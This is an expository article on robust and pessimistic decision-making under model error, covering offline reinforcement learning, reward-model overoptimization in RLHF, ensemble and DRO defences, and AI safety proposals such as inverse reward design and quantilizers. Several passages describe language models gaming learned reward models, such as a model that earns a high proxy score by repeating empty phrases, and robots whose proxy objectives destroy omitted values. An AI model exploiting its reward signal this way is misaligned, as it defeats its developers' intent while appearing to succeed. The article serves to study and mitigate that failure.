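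If λ·u is at least the most that a wrong prediction could add to the policy's value at each step, the policy's value in the penalized model is a lower bound on its real value. However, *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that the method in practice relies on heuristics for the size of the prediction error. In the original tests, two measures of uncertainty both gave significantly better results than no penalty.

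Newer methods outperform conservative Q-learning and MOPO. In a 2025 comparison on 12 D4RL datasets of simulated movement, those two averaged 61.6 and 70.3, while VIPO, a more recent conservative method, averaged 83.6.

### Recent results with and without a penalty

That comparison comes from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method, NEUBAY, has no penalty. It trains 100 models of the environment, treats each as equally likely to be true and looks for the policy with the highest average reward across them. The policy has a memory, so during use it can learn which model fits and adapt.

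An example with two slot machines illustrates the idea. The first pays out half the time, and the records contain only this machine. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty plays the first machine for all 100 rounds. An agent that averages over the models tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. If ten rounds are enough to tell which is better, trying the second machine loses about 4 payouts when it pays out 10 percent of the time and gains about 40 when it pays out 90 percent of the time. But this benefit comes from new trials after deployment, which can't help a drone that crashes on its first attempt.

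NEUBAY's average scores are close to those of the best conservative methods on one benchmark and well below them on others:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, simulated movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, simulated movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
| D4RL, ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

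NEUBAY set a new record on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Data quality and coverage explain much of the variation in its results. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY. On the 12 D4RL movement datasets, small penalties left the average score at about 80, while the two largest lowered it to 73.1 and 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one for the one-legged robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. In the maze tasks, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43 to 5, although the data there are narrow and pessimism might be expected to help.

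This comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because they had tuned the other settings for it. They also chose two settings per dataset by testing policies in the real environment, and reported the best results. This is common practice, and their competitors did the same, but a planner with only a fixed dataset can't. All the reported figures are somewhat too high because of the optimizer's curse.

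Without the penalty, NEUBAY could still overestimate future value. It controls this with long imagined sequences, often of 64 to 512 steps, which replace most of the estimated future value with predicted rewards. With γ = 0.99, a value estimate has a weight of 95 percent after 5 steps but only 8 percent after 256. The method ends a sequence when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. Lowering this threshold so that sequences ended much earlier reduced the average on the movement datasets from 80.1 to 22.5 and made the value estimates far too high. The threshold therefore limits how far the agent relies on its models, although the method doesn't subtract anything from uncertain rewards.

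### When the penalty costs value

If the data contain the same number of trials of every action, all the margins are equal, and the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules make the same choice. The seller's Wasserstein set was harmless for the same reason. With broad data, the harm comes from penalties that are uneven or that stay large when the evidence is good. In Ni and colleagues' tests, heavy penalties significantly worsened the results on 6 of 8 datasets from poor policies.

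In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that uneven pessimism also does more harm than strong pessimism when an agent faces new situations. They trained networks to control a two-jointed arm mounted at one of four points on a circle, then tested them with the arm at other points. Rotation doesn't change the task, so it shouldn't change an action's value. Performance stayed close to optimal when the pessimistic values respected this symmetry, even if they were too low by ten times the maximum reward, but it fell with increasing pessimism when they violated the symmetry. However, the theory behind the experiment assumes that the pessimistic values still rank a best action first in training, so it excludes the most direct harm a penalty can do, which is to make a worse action look best.

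Badly calibrated uncertainty can change which action the pessimist picks. Suppose action C averages 0.6 over 100 trials and action D averages 0.7 over 50. Their 95 percent lower bounds are 0.48 and 0.53, so the pessimist picks D. If the margins are three times too wide, the bounds are 0.23 and 0.18, and the pessimist picks C. If the margins are too narrow, the pessimist makes the same errors as the greedy rule. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that common measures of model uncertainty were good at detecting wrong predictions but less accurate at detecting situations far from the data.

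The weight of the penalty, λ, matters as much as the measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) varied λ for a four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high imagined rewards by exploiting errors in the model. At 2 or more, it was overly cautious and stayed close to familiar situations. A value of 1 worked well, but the best value depends on the scale of the rewards and of the uncertainty measure, so it doesn't carry over to other problems.

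Conservative Q-learning is particularly weak when useful actions are rare in the data, because its penalty depends on an action's share of the records rather than the number of trials. If an action makes up 1 percent of the records and the policy would choose it half the time, its estimate falls by 49α, even if that 1 percent is 10,000 trials and the action's value is well known. In theory, α can shrink as data accumulate, but the same α applies to every action. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with increasing amounts of random behaviour and found that the method's performance declined as the random share rose. A margin based on the number of trials avoids this problem, but it still rejects a good action that appears only twice in the records.

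## Uncertain reward models in language-model training

A developer who trains a language model on human judgements is in much the same position as the offline agent. The developer fits a reward model to a limited set of judgements, and training then searches for text that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can achieve a lot. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a 2022 experiment with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Human raters preferred its answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

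### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer first collects comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two responses, a and b, and marks the better one. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a reward r and that people choose a with probability

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

The developer then trains a neural network, the reward model, to assign rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, for example, the formula predicts that the first wins 73 percent of comparisons.

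The language model is the policy π, which gives every possible response to a prompt a probability. In the last stage, the developer adjusts it to maximize

E[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where r̂ is the reward model's score, π₀ is the language model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The weight β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀.

Researchers call r̂ the proxy reward because it stands in for what people want. Asking people about every new response would cost too much, so most experiments judge the result with a second, more trusted reward model, whose score is called the gold reward.

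### Why the gold reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked both rewards. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and used the labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Writing d for √KL(π‖π₀), they found that the gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

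- best-of-n sampling: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Meanwhile the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

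The optimizer's curse explains part of this. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, each normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. By Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula, a response's expected gold reward is then half its proxy reward. If the response with the highest proxy reward is chosen from 16, its proxy reward averages 2.50 and its gold reward 1.25. If it is chosen from 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between the two rewards grows, but so does the gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that independent, well-behaved noise cannot produce the decline they observed. Such a decline requires heavier-tailed noise, or errors that depend on the response.

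Errors of the second kind are easy to find. The reward model learns from typical responses, and optimization moves the policy toward unusual ones. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) shows a response from a heavily over-optimized model that was asked to name a company that gives back to its community. The response names none and repeats phrases about transparency and integrity to the end, but it received a proxy reward of 7.1 and a gold reward of −0.9. The straight line fitted to treatment benefits in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* failed in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly treats the problem as decision-making with a misspecified model.

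*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces it in a model with only five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. The proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As optimization strengthens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40.

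The winner's curse can also arise when developers decide which changes to a system to keep. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that lowers performance by e, tested with normally distributed measurement error of standard deviation e. If the developer accepts the change only when the test shows an improvement, the accepted measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53e on average. The change then appears to raise performance by about 0.53e when it actually lowers it by e.

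### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move into unfamiliar text. For a given β, the best policy is

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β).

If the reward model overrates a response by 1, the response's odds relative to correctly rated ones rise by a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 for β = 1, 148 for β = 0.2 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a similar general result, that the harm from an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

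In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked only like stopping training early. At a given distance from π₀, the gold reward was the same with and without it. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Distance from π₀ is also an imperfect guide to error. In a second version of the five-output model, the proxy overrates an output that is already common, so the true reward falls from the start. One policy chosen from a narrowly limited family had a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04. A KL penalty protects mainly against errors in text that π₀ rarely produces.

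### Several reward models instead of one

Another protection is to train several reward models R₁, …, R_k and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- minimum: minᵢ Rᵢ
- disagreement penalty: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

Suppose five reward models all give one response a score of 2, while a second response gets 4 from four of them and −1 from the fifth. The second response has the higher mean, 3 against 2, but the first has the higher minimum, 2 against −1. The first also scores higher under the disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5, because the second response's variance of 4 lowers its score from 3 to 1.

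Coste and colleagues optimized a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five small reward models and judged the results with a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. They reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 75 percent over the average single reward model. Over-optimization did not appear even with 12,500 samples when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalized disagreement, but it did when they used the mean score.

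With reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to do so, and its final gold reward was significantly lower. In this experiment, pessimism about rewards therefore allowed the policy to move further from π₀ and achieve a higher gold reward.

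The five reward models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the data. Errors that all five share produce no disagreement, so the ensemble can't detect them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles are more robust under optimization when their members come from separate pretraining runs, though separate pretraining takes far more computation than repeating the final training step.

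### A probability distribution for each reward

Coste and colleagues chose λ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from distributionally robust optimization (DRO). They replace the single score with a probability distribution p for the reward of each response. An imagined opponent may replace p with any distribution Q but pays β·KL(Q‖p) for the change. The lowest value the opponent can achieve is

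−β · ln E_p[e^(−r/β)],

and training uses this number as the reward.

The formula approaches the mean as β grows, because the opponent is kept close to p, and the minimum as β approaches zero. If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², the result is exactly μ − s²/(2β), which is the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the same β as in the KL penalty for simplicity, though the two could differ.

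The normal approximation can be far too pessimistic. For the response with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, the exact formula gives 0.58 when β = 1 and −0.68 when β = 0.2, while the approximation gives 1 and −7. The value of −7 is far below the lowest score from any ensemble member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default because small ensembles provide too little information for anything finer. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 percent.

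Their main argument is theoretical, and it requires the distribution to reflect how wrong the reward model is. Replacing −β with β in both places gives an optimistic version, which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The reason to choose pessimism is therefore to prevent exploitation of errors. A developer who trusted p and wanted only the highest expected reward would use the mean.

### Pessimism without a reward model

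Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that r̂(y) equals β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The constant cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards.

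The policy can still fit errors in the comparisons. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped considerably. Stopping training when the error on held-out comparisons was lowest did not give the best model.

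Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate policy on each, using a slightly pessimistic form of DPO. Apart from a correction factor for each policy, it then generates responses with probability

π(y) proportional to the smallest of π₁(y), …, π_L(y).

Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The smaller probabilities for each response are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which become 0.83, 0.17 and 0 after rescaling. A response can therefore appear only if every policy gives it some probability. To sample from this distribution, the developer draws a response from one policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the smallest probability any policy gives it, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. In the example, this accepts 60 percent of draws. The larger experiments use a faster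 approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

PEPO's win rates rose until L reached two or three, then leveled off. For two of the models, they fell at larger L because each policy learned from less data. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76 percent of comparisons with the starting model, while two other pessimistic versions of DPO won 71 and 70 percent. Barla and colleagues chose each method's training length to maximize these same win rates, so all three figures are probably somewhat too high.

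They also prove that PEPO, like the pessimistic offline agent, can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, and the data required grow with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses. Ordinary text has so many possible responses that the experiments are better evidence for PEPO than the theorem is.

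*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) addresses a different error, which arises when future users' preferences differ from the annotators'. It puts an ambiguity set around the distribution of the preference data and reports better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on preference mixtures absent from training.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data made reasoning models exploit the reward model more when they were later trained on newly generated responses.

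### Protecting value or protecting regret

All these methods lower the value of uncertain responses. Wang and colleagues instead protect against regret, the criterion the seller used to order 84 units. For each prompt, they allow the rewards of all responses to be wrong by at most δ in total and compare two rules.

Value-robust DRO maximizes the lowest possible expected reward. An opponent does the most damage by lowering the reward of the most probable response, so the rule is

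maximize Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ · maxᵢ πᵢ.

The regret rule minimizes the largest gap between the policy and the best response. Here the opponent picks a response i and raises its reward by δ. The policy shares in this gain only to the extent that it uses response i, so the rule is

minimize maxᵢ { r̂ᵢ + δ·(1 − πᵢ) } − Σ πⱼr̂ⱼ.

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. Both rules give the third response zero probability. If the first has probability p, the expected proxy reward is 2 + p. For p of at least 0.5, DRO's guaranteed value is 2 + p − 2p = 2 − p, so it is highest at p = 0.5. The regret is 3 − 3p if the opponent raises the first reward and p if it raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 0.75.

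The table adds a policy with a KL penalty, for β = 1 and a starting model that uses all three responses equally often:

| Policy | Probabilities | Reward if the proxy is right | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| KL penalty | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 2.64 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| Value-robust DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Regret rule | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

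DRO gives the first two responses equal probability although the proxy rates one of them higher. The regret rule keeps most of this information. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as DRO. In that case, however, the unprotected policy earns the most. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, the order reverses, with DRO earning 1.5, the regret rule 1.25 and the unprotected policy 1.

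As δ grows, both rules approach equal probabilities for every response. A language model that sampled this way would produce gibberish, so the error budget has to stay moderate.

### The 2026 comparison

A developer can't list every possible response, so Wang and colleagues sample 16 per prompt and add a bonus to the proxy rewards. The bonus is larger for responses with a high proxy reward and a low probability. In their best version, several responses share the bonus, and δ grows with the policy's KL distance from its starting point. The extra computation is negligible.

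They tested nine methods on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. PPO and GRPO are the standard training algorithms without extra protection. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7 percent of pairs, and no run used a KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest average gold reward, measured from the starting level, and the proxy reward at that moment:

| Method | Protection | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak |
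|---|---|---|---|
| Regret rule, shared bonus | Regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | None | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | None | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret rule, bonus to one response | Regret | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalty | Value | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| BSPO | Penalty for text unlike the training data | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble, mean | Averaging | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM | Penalty from an auxiliary reward model | 0.87 | 2.90 |
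| DRO | Value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Value-robust DRO did worse than no protection, and the best regret method did better. The methods differed more with a less accurate proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6 percent of pairs. They performed about equally with a proxy that agreed on 95.2 percent, as expected when there is little error to protect against.

Several features of the test favour the winning method, which is the authors' own. They tuned it with the gold model, trying 20 combinations of two settings for its best version, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates its score. They don't describe a similar search for DRO or the standard algorithms. DRO also used a fixed error budget, while the winning method's budget grew during training. The version of the regret rule that gave the bonus to a single response stayed below PPO, so the choice of regret over value doesn't account for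 the whole gain.

The judge was another reward model, which had also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to train the proxy. Human preferences are less consistent than a reward model's labels. The experiment also used short responses and a very small language model, so its results give little indication of the ranking at the scale of commercial systems.

### Why pessimism helped in some tests

Coste and colleagues compared rewards after a fixed amount of training, when an unprotected policy may already have declined, while Wang and colleagues compared peak rewards. This difference may explain why their ensemble results seem to conflict. Comparing peaks hides much of the benefit of preventing a decline, because a developer can stop at the peak only with access to the gold reward. Wang and colleagues also built their ensembles from small general-purpose networks but started the single proxy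 from an existing reward model, so weaker members may account for some of the ensembles' poor performance.

DRO also scored low partly because of its uncertainty set. The penalty δ·maxᵢ πᵢ depends only on how concentrated the policy is, so it is the same for a well-understood response as for a strange one. An ensemble penalizes responses on which its members disagree, and PEPO penalizes those that lack support in part of the data. The successful forms of value pessimism use evidence about where errors are likely. PEPO also worked on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, far larger than the one in the regret experiment.

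### Training at larger scale

Developers often combine RLHF with a KL penalty, but some large-scale projects have dropped it, including two from 2025 that Wang and colleagues cite. Jingcheng Hu and colleagues trained reasoning models with ordinary PPO and no KL penalty. Qiying Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from a GRPO-style method, arguing that the model can move far from its starting point if that supports better reasoning.

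Hu and colleagues used rewards computed by fixed rules. Such rules can be wrong, but they don't extrapolate from a sample of human comparisons. Hu and colleagues' success without a KL penalty therefore shows that the penalty is unnecessary for some rewards, but it doesn't show whether a developer can safely omit it when the reward is a learned model of human preferences.

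## Errors outside the protected set

Each protective method depends on an assumption about the errors. Robust optimization assumes that the true parameters lie in the uncertainty set. A planner who calibrates a set or trains a reward model on data assumes that future conditions will resemble the data. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds, and a wider margin may not restore it.

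### Three ways to miss an error

In the ordering problem, a seller who protects against demand distributions within a Wasserstein distance of 5 of the forecast orders 100 units, which guarantees an expected profit of at least 350. Suppose the model leaves out a cost of 3 for disposing of each unsold unit. An order of 100 leaves 40 units unsold on average, so the cost reduces expected profit from 400 to 280, although the demand forecast is exactly right. With the cost in the model, the best order is 60, which has an expected profit of 306.7. The ambiguity set covers only errors in demand, so its radius doesn't account for disposal costs. An omitted constraint can do more damage, because the seller can't carry out the plan at all if the shop holds only 80 units.

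The error can also grow as the decision moves away from the data. Suppose the seller chooses the price p and buys exactly what customers order. At prices of 9, 10 and 11, the seller has sold 63, 60 and 57 units, which suggests a demand of 90 − 3p. The seller allows for an error of 5 units. The worst-case profit, (p − 2)(85 − 3p), reaches its maximum of 520 at a price of about 15.2. But a competitor charges 14, so at 15.2 the seller keeps only 10 customers and earns 132. The margin of 5 was far too small at that price, although it was more than enough at the tested prices. If the margin grew by 10 units for each 1 added to the price beyond 11, the seller would stop at 11 and earn 513. The penalties on uncertain predictions in offline reinforcement learning work the same way.

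Conditions may change after the planner calibrates the set. If a seller uses the lowest of 19 recorded demands as the set's lower limit, the next demand should fall below it at most 5 percent of the time. But if demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and its mean drops from 60 to 45, this probability rises to 38 percent. More of the old records would not help, because demand would fall below even the exact fifth percentile of the old distribution 44 percent of the time.

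### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study omitted terms in the objective of an AI system. A human cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot, their word for any AI agent, a proxy objective that covers only J of them. They make these assumptions:

- The human's utility rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of all of them.
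- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot raises the proxy as far as it can, and nothing else limits what it does to the omitted attributes.

If an omitted attribute is above its lowest level, the robot can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This raises the proxy, so the robot has not finished optimizing. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level.

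Whether the human ends up worse off depends on the trade-offs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They prove that optimization then drives utility below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every choice of J attributes and every optimization algorithm.

In their example, a website ranks content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the four values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6 and can't fall below zero, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the proxy is optimized, utility can rise from 18 to 20, when all four values equal 5. At the proxy's optimum, revenue and engagement quality are each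 7.07 and the other two values are zero, so utility is 14.1.

Worst-case protection can guarantee the human no more than a gain of zero here, achieved by switching the robot off immediately, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. To do better, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes no resources. The human can then secure a gain by including the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and by updating the proxy before the ranking of attributes changes. Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. Under further assumptions about the shape of utility and the resource limit, combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible state. But the first remedy requires the human to know which attributes matter most, and for the second, a robot can hardly hold constant an attribute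 that nobody has listed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the problem with the economics of incentives, where paying an agent for measurable results can draw effort away from what the employer wants.

An objective can also do harm by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a goal worth M and a proxy that wrongly adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent at a means to that goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time elsewhere before it can try again. If M is 100 and each return takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 1 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore never goes on to the goal, although the proxy is wrong in only one place.

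### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty in language-model training may not limit the effect of a wrong reward if large errors are too common. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high level falls more slowly than any exponential function of that level.

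Their proof raises the probability of errors above a threshold t to c/t and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. The average error then rises by about c or more, since those errors all exceed t. If the starting model produces errors above t with probability p(t), the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / p(t) ).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. With c = 10, the two kinds of tail compare as follows:

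| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL divergence if p(t) = t⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if p(t) = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 come from essentially the old distribution. If V has a light tail, its average barely changes, while the proxy reward rises by at least 10. With a larger c, the proxy reward can rise by any amount with almost no KL divergence. The opponent in the Wasserstein example similarly moved ever smaller probabilities to ever larger demands.

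The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true value could grow too. They think failure is more likely when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise the proxy reward by trading ordinary quality for more extreme rare errors.

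They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. The larger reward model's scores for random text gave ambiguous evidence about heavy tails. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

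This suggests that the heavy-tailed failure is unlikely for those two models. It is weak evidence about other models, because the search covered a tiny share of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and future rewards may come from other sources, such as financial profit, which is heavy-tailed. A developer can rule out the failure by capping the reward, but a capped reward gives a trading agent no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

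Light tails are not sufficient either. The paper proves that if the error is also independent of V and V has no upper limit, true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But suppose V is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for responses with V between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. Almost all extreme scores then come from these mediocre responses, so even the strongest selection can't raise average true value above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why the gold reward fell in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

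### Interpreting a reward in its context

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward w̃ that produces good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w) proportional to exp( β · (value under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training) ).

Here w is the true reward and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution over true rewards. If the training environment contains no lava, the reward for lava has no effect on behaviour there, so its posterior is as wide as the prior, even if the designer wrote down zero.

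The robot draws a sample of possible rewards from the posterior and picks the route whose worst-case reward is highest. Suppose the sampled rewards for a lava cell are −10, 0 and 10, and crossing two such cells saves four steps worth 1 each. The average gain from crossing is 4, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses. The worst case is 4 − 20 = −16, so the robot that maximizes worst-case reward goes around.

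The sample of rewards replaces the uncertainty set. Its main advantage is that the sampled rewards vary widely where the designer had no reason to think about the reward, so the designer doesn't have to foresee lava. Simulated tests used training maps of dirt and grass and test maps with 5 percent lava. The cautious robot, which planned with the sampled rewards, reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each terrain directly. With only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava detector, it also did better than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the known terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which made it harder to tell where the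 reward was uncertain.

The worst case depends on where zero reward is set, which is arbitrary. If one action has zero reward under every sampled w, the cautious robot prefers it to any action with negative reward under even one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a baseline, and the baseline that worked best in their test was the average behaviour in training. They also found it safer to take the worst reward separately at each step than once for the whole route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same options for risk-averse planning.

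The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even something valuable such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. They do not prove a bound on the harm. The method needs a prior that includes a good approximation of the true reward, and their version assumes linear rewards, independent mistakes by the designer and planning problems small enough to solve repeatedly.

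### A worst case over likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that robust Markov decision processes require roughly correct transition probabilities everywhere. An agent could learn these only by visiting the failures it should avoid. Their own agent considers a countable class of world-models, which may be as broad as all computable ones, and repeats these steps:

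1. Update the probability of every world-model from the history so far.
2. Take the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β.
3. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models.
4. Let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action if the worst-case value is zero or if the mentor might earn much more.

Let E be an event that has never happened. The class contains a model that matches the true world until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No data can separate the two before E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at some constant c. If β is high enough to include the second model, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

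(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world. If c·w is one in a million, a risk of 1 percent requires β = 0.99999999. Nobody has to define E or recognize it when it happens, as long as a program could detect it within the computing limits that define the class.

The most probable world-models replace the uncertainty set. The drawback is that the same bound applies to beneficial events without precedent, which the agent leaves to its mentor. Over time, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and its requests for help become rare. The agent can also surpass the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent comes to choose the better one more than half the time.

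Cohen and Hutter prove these performance results only in the limit, with no bound on how long the results take to hold. In general, no computer could carry out the calculations, and Cohen and Hutter leave open whether a practical approximation would keep the guarantee. The proof also requires that the true world belongs to the class. The mentor must be safe too, because the bound doesn't cover what the mentor does.

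### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer needs no model of what might be wrong with the objective. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random with probability proportional to D.

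The quantilizer chooses an action a with a probability of at most D(a)/q. If h(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that the proxy overlooks, its expected harm is

Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a).

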